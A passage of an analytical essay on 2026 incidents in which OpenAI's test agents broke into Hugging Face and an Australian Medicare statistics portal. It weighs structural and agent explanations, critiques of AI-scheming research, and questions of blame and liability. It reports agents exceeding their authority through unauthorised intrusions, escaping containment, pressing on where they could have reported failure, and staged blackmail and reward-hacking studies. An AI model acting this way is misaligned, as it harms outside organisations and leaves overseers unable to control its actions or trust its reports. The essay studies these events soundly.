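The two framings mostly answer different questions about the July attack. An explanation of why tens of thousands of very persistent agents existed, and why they ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's customers get, has to include what companies want from AI and how OpenAI organised its testing. OpenAI says that models able to work persistently for long periods are crucial for complex tasks, so the company was trying to produce the trait that made the agents dangerous. Competition between AI companies can't explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face and not a bank, or why they carried on after many of them already had their flags, because it was the same whichever target they chose. Explaining those choices requires including what the agents were trying to find out.

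When a harm needs two causes, the shares attributed to each add up to more than the total. Suppose 40 out of 100 test runs end in a break-in. With better supervision and the same model, the figure would be 2, and with a less persistent model and the same supervision, it would be 1. Supervision then accounts for 38 of the 40 break-ins and the model for 39, which adds up to 77. Both figures are correct, because each is the number of break-ins that one change alone would prevent.

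The structural and agent explanations do compete when people have to predict what a single remedy will achieve. If only the structural view is right, the details of the model should matter little once the rules and incentives are right. The events of the first week of July count against this, at least for rules as weak as OpenAI's were then. The agent view alone implies that the danger ends when the misbehaving model is removed. OpenAI withdrew its internal model in July, but this seems to have prevented another escape for only about two months. In September, another of its research models got out through a configuration error, though with far less serious results.

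How long a remedy has to last therefore affects which explanation is more useful. The engineer on call tonight needs to know what the agents are trying to do so that she can guess where they will go next. A regulator planning for the next ten years can assume that particular models will be replaced, and has more reason to ask why companies keep building persistent ones and rushing their testing. The regulator still can't ignore agency. A rule that requires a company to check its agents' transcripts, for example, is much less useful if the agents can tamper with the transcripts.

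## Where talk of AI agents claims too much

Much of the evidence that AI agents act on goals comes from reading what they wrote while they worked. Psychologists once drew equally bold conclusions from the signs that apes made, but most of those conclusions did not hold up after one psychologist counted the signs systematically.

### Lessons from the ape-language research

In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner took in an infant chimpanzee called Washoe and taught her American Sign Language. She learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird", which seemed to be a phrase she had invented. A gorilla called Koko learned more than 1,000 signs. Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped to take his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, to the African jungle as an interpreter. But when he analysed recordings of every session with Nim, he found that the trainers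 had been cueing Nim without realising it, and that Nim's most famous "sentence", sixteen signs long, was a string of demands for an orange. The field lost its funding after Terrace published.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) make four criticisms of research on AI *scheming*, where they see similar mistakes. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend. They wrote the paper at the UK AI Security Institute and want better evidence because they take the danger seriously.

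| Complaint | In the ape research | In research on AI scheming |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on anecdotes | "Water bird" became famous, but nobody had worked out how often such pairings would turn up by luck | GPT-4 supposedly tricked a hired worker into solving a test that keeps out bots, but a researcher had suggested the hiring site and did the browsing |
| No hypotheses or control conditions | Nobody ruled out that trainers were prompting the animals | One study of cheating at chess counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, though they may just have been bad moves |
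| Weak theory | Researchers assumed they would know language when they saw it | Models receive conflicting instructions, and nobody has defined when following one of them counts as scheming |
| Exaggerated interpretation | Koko's trainer called herself the gorilla's mother | One preprint uses the word "pretending" 137 times of a system that may have no identity of its own to hide |

Many of the AI studies used staged scenarios. In one, a model played a company's assistant and learned that an employee who stood in its way was having an affair. It sometimes resorted to blackmail, but the researchers had closed off the other ways of reaching its goal. Summerfield and colleagues also point out that much of the apparent threat comes from the cover story. A model told both to finish some maths problems and to shut itself down may do either. It might waver in the same way if told to recommend one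 dessert and also that another was better, but nobody would consider that dangerous.

Much of this criticism doesn't apply to the July attack on Hugging Face, because nobody gave the agents a role to play and their instructions prohibited what they did. Some of it still applies, because OpenAI included impossible tasks and so accidentally left many agents with no legitimate way to succeed, much as the blackmail researchers did on purpose. But the agents could still have reported that they had failed.

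The incident reports are weakest on control conditions, because nobody can rerun an incident with one thing changed. Summerfield and colleagues praise an Anthropic experiment that varied only whether the supposed user was on a free or a paid plan, and so showed what was driving the model's behaviour. OpenAI's comparison of its research harness with its public one comes closest to this kind of control, but its results are preliminary.

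The dull hypothesis that models do what people tell them fully explains some cases. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI on one such case, a hacking test by the security firm Irregular in which the target's made-up name happened to match a real website's address. The test machines were connected to the internet by mistake, and the model broke into the real site, treating it as part of the exercise.

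The complaint that the evidence is anecdotal is weaker than it was in 2025, because some of it now comes from outside the laboratories and sceptics can count it themselves, as Terrace counted signs. In late May, OpenAI's agents began leaving large numbers of links on a dormant German wiki. The researchers who investigated published their data, and Willison turned it into a database that anyone can search. Fortune reported in September that others had found close to 30 edits by agents on a chemistry teacher's wiki, and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a task on Iowa cancer statistics.

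A count of incidents also needs a total to compare it with. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), about an intrusion in Australia, says that OpenAI found it by reviewing "billions" of agent runs. By October the company had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. If "billions" means two billion, that is about one organisation for every 20 million runs. The figure is very rough, because the review was unfinished and many runs may have hit the same organisation, but it does suggest that the worst cases are poor evidence of what agents usually do. A break-in still counts as one at that rate, although a chimpanzee that produced real sentences so rarely could not be said to talk.

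Summerfield and colleagues also suspect motivated reasoning, since a small, close-knit community that already believed in the danger wrote most of the papers. In 2026, however, much of the evidence came from OpenAI, which had every reason to play the danger down. Fortune reported that OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters had published the story, and that it asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so. Koko's trainer wanted to publicise the gorilla's signs, but OpenAI had the opposite incentive, so its accounts probably leave things out more often than they exaggerate.

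The investigators' account of the agents' motives deserves less trust. Their AI assistants tended to adopt the agents' point of view, an uncomfortable parallel to the Gardners raising the chimpanzee Washoe as their child. Summerfield and colleagues consider a model's written reasoning suggestive but warn against taking it literally.

Saying that an AI agent schemes is a stronger claim than saying that it acts. Terrace showed that Nim had no grammar, but his explanation still gave Nim a goal. Nim wanted the orange and had learned that frantic signing brought treats sooner. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut to its reward. An agent that tries one thing after another until it gets a pass mark may not be a schemer, but we can't explain what it did without mentioning the pass mark. Summerfield and colleagues accept that agents can have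 goals, writing that "agents can already form goals that were not instructed by humans", such as downloading a software library to solve a coding problem.

People seem to detect agents too readily. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe a theory that this habit helped our ancestors survive, because mistaking a bush for a predator is less dangerous than mistaking a predator for a bush. Some people reason similarly about AI and would treat almost any sign of scheming as evidence while there is still time to act. Summerfield and colleagues reply that the stakes should not affect what researchers conclude. It may be reasonable to take precautions because of a weak sign of scheming, as long as researchers don't report that they have found scheming.

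### Normal technology and cultural technology

Some critics accept that these things happened but object that "agent" is the wrong name for what did them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control. They class it with electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They expect AI to spread over decades, as organisations become able to absorb it. They think familiar safeguards will do much to keep it under control, such as the computer security rule that a program should have access only to what its task requires. They also expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI.

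The events of 2026 fit much of this. OpenAI's agents shared a password that many of them did not need, and the repairs were largely ordinary security work. Controlling AI has also become a big job. Information Age reports that OpenAI spends more than $500,000 a day reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents. AI models help with the reviewing, so not all of the new work goes to people.

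One of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments is weaker. They doubt that a badly misaligned system would get into a position to do great harm, because it would first have to prove itself in less important jobs. But nobody had given the July agents a job. They were in a test, and most of them ran on a model that OpenAI had never released. Slow adoption limits what can go wrong at the firms that buy AI, but it protects much less against accidents on the developer's own machines. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the damage was modest and that better isolation would probably have prevented it.

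Whether a technology is normal also has little to do with whether it acts. Guard dogs are normal, and people control them with leashes, training and the law, but anyone facing one would still be wise to consider what it is trying to do.

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans group large AI models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), because each lets people use what many others have learned. For example, a market price sums up in one number what thousands of buyers and sellers know, and a language model does something similar with a huge body of text. They think that treating the models mainly as intelligent agents distracts from this function.

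Their account describes well where a model's abilities come from. The July agents knew how to attack a server largely because people had written about it. The account is less helpful once a harness has put the model to work for several days. What people wrote doesn't explain why an agent tries a second route after finding the first one blocked. The comparison with bureaucracies is closer, because a bureaucracy also acts on the information it stores, for instance by sending out tax bills.

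As a compromise, Freire and colleagues call a system an *agentic tool* if it can pursue specified goals with some autonomy while its objectives, constraints and conditions of use "remain grounded in human design and use". The term conveys that the system acts, without implying that it has intentions like a person's or bears moral responsibility. It fits the invoice agent well on most days. But the definition somewhat overstates how well constraints hold, since the July agents went past constraints that humans had designed.

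### Who answered for the Medicare breach

In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue that the word "agent" can do political harm. They see agency as a status people assign to one another, not a property that a system can have more or less of. Borrowing from linguistic anthropology, they divide agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is the capacity to control one's behaviour, design it for a purpose and anticipate how others will react. Accountability covers praise, blame, and the rights and duties that go with an action. They checked six definitions of an agent from AI research in the 1990s. All six included some flexibility, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included any accountability, in the form of an expectation that an agent will return a favour.

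If the public believes that a model acted, the company that built it may be able to pass the blame to the model. Timaite and Castelle warn that making AI agents legal persons would allow "agency washing", in which firms avoid liability for what their products do.

In *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, the summary of a conference talk, Bryson (2026) distinguishes agency from legal and moral agency. She refers back to a 2017 paper in which she and two legal scholars warned that people could use legal personality for machines to shield themselves from liability. She is also horrified by people who "blithely give password and credit card control to systems no one has validated". In this case the users themselves lose, because they trust a program as they might trust an employee whose references somebody had checked.

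An incident in Australia tests the worry about blame. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age reports that it first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal that the government agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password, read parts of internal program files, and created a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence of access to patients' records. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, and on 10 September it emailed Services Australia at an address for tips from the public.

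Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the Prime Minister's media release, which said that "a rogue AI agent" had "infiltrated government websites". Describing the breach this way did not protect OpenAI from scrutiny. A parliamentary committee questioned its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, in Sydney on 6 October. He began with an apology and called the company's response "not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear.

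OpenAI's explanations drew on several of the categories, and each could have served as an excuse. Edison, in *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable*, quotes the company as saying that the model "took actions that we had not authorised it to take", which treats the model as an actor. At the hearing Kwon said that agents "can be used in an accidental way, which is what happened here", which treats the agent as a tool and the event as an accident. He also advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites, which treats agents as part of the environment, like bad weather. The risk that Timaite and Castelle describe is real, but it also arises when AI is described as a tool or an environment.

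Talk of agents might even have made OpenAI report the breach sooner. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said nobody contacted ministers because staff were treating the breach as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact the technical people on the other side. If the same staff had learned that an employee had broken into a foreign government's server, they would probably have phoned someone senior instead of writing to a tip-off inbox.

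Timaite and Castelle can point out that an apology is easy to make. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that OpenAI is not expected to face penalties for this breach. Edison adds that a prosecutor would have to show something beyond harm, such as a failure to take reasonable precautions. But the evidence suggests that gaps in the law protect the company more than any public belief in the model's guilt does. Timaite and Castelle themselves cite an experiment in which people who saw a robot cause harm tended to look for a human to hold accountable.

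Their theory has more trouble with what happened before anybody noticed. For almost two months nobody knew there had been a breach, so nobody had assigned agency to anything. Yet the agent had already met a barrier at one government website and moved on to another. Any explanation of why it broke into the Medicare portal has to mention the figures it was looking for. Whether someone is accountable does depend on how other people treat them, but the explanation of the break-in did not change between June and September.

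They also rely on the anthropologist Paul Kockelman, who argues that language models have access to neighbouring words but hardly any to the world those words describe. His argument sets aside models connected to other software, so it doesn't cover an agent that writes a file to a government server and then reads it back.

### Liability for those who delegate

Recognising that one party acted does not free another from liability. If a delivery driver speeds and hits a cyclist, the law can make the employer pay, even though the driver chose to speed. Lawyers call this *vicarious liability*, and Timaite and Castelle mention legal scholars who think it could work for AI agents, which have no money of their own. Kolt's comparison of AI agents with human delegates also supports this idea.

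The rule has limits, and OpenAI's statement that it had not authorised the model's actions recalls Chesterman's point about agents who exceed their authority. But courts often distinguish between work the employer never assigned and assigned work done in a forbidden way. Someone at OpenAI had assigned the research on medical spending, so the break-in looks more like the second. It is unclear how a court would apply this distinction to software.

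Australia may settle part of it by law. On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, one proposal is a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would be guilty if it was responsible for developing a model that "engages in harmful conduct" and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The wording attributes the conduct to the model, though the company would commit the offence. Australia already has a similar offence for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials, and it does not imply that the person who paid the bribe did nothing. The proposal also resembles Floridi and Sanders's idea that software can be the source of a harm without being to blame for it.

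The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". He was comparing the computer to a gun, the standard example of an instrument. So the government described AI as both an instrument and an actor on the same day, and it proposed to hold the company responsible either way.

### Fear of machines and fear of institutions

The disagreement over the word "agent" partly reflects two different fears. Western University's *We the Doomers*, an essay by an engineering academic, connects them to two academic traditions. Computer scientists ask how an agent can achieve a goal it is given, and pay little attention to who sets the goal. The author once worked at IBM with such "agents", which decided which warehouse aisle a bulk order should come from. Economists always study agents together with the principal who employs them. The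 essay uses the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who fears that AI systems themselves could become an existential danger, to represent the first tradition. It uses the economist Daron Acemoglu, who warns that AI will not make most people better off unless they build institutions accountable to them, to represent the second.

The author used to think that computer scientists were wrong to ignore the principal, but now sees some sense in it. If democratic institutions can't effectively regulate the companies that deploy agents, leaving those institutions out of the analysis may change little. Both camps therefore think the principal is weak, but people who fear machines tend to want better-designed agents, while people who fear institutions want stronger institutions.

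Both of them can cite the Medicare breach. OpenAI took almost two months to discover what its own agent had done and another month to disclose it. Services Australia's staff did not see OpenAI's email for almost 36 hours, and the Prime Minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email was sent. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without that email. Stronger institutions would have shortened these delays, while a better-designed agent would have avoided the breach by reporting that it could not get the figures.

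Australia's plans so far do more for the first remedy than the second. The planned regulator could commission independent tests of models, but most of the published proposals concern reporting, penalties and the duties of companies and agencies. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the recommendations don't create any new duty yet, and the government does not plan to introduce its AI legislation until 2027. Even without a law, OpenAI has become quicker to disclose breaches. KBC reports that the company told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours, a week before Kwon's hearing. But companies still decide for themselves whether to report a breach.
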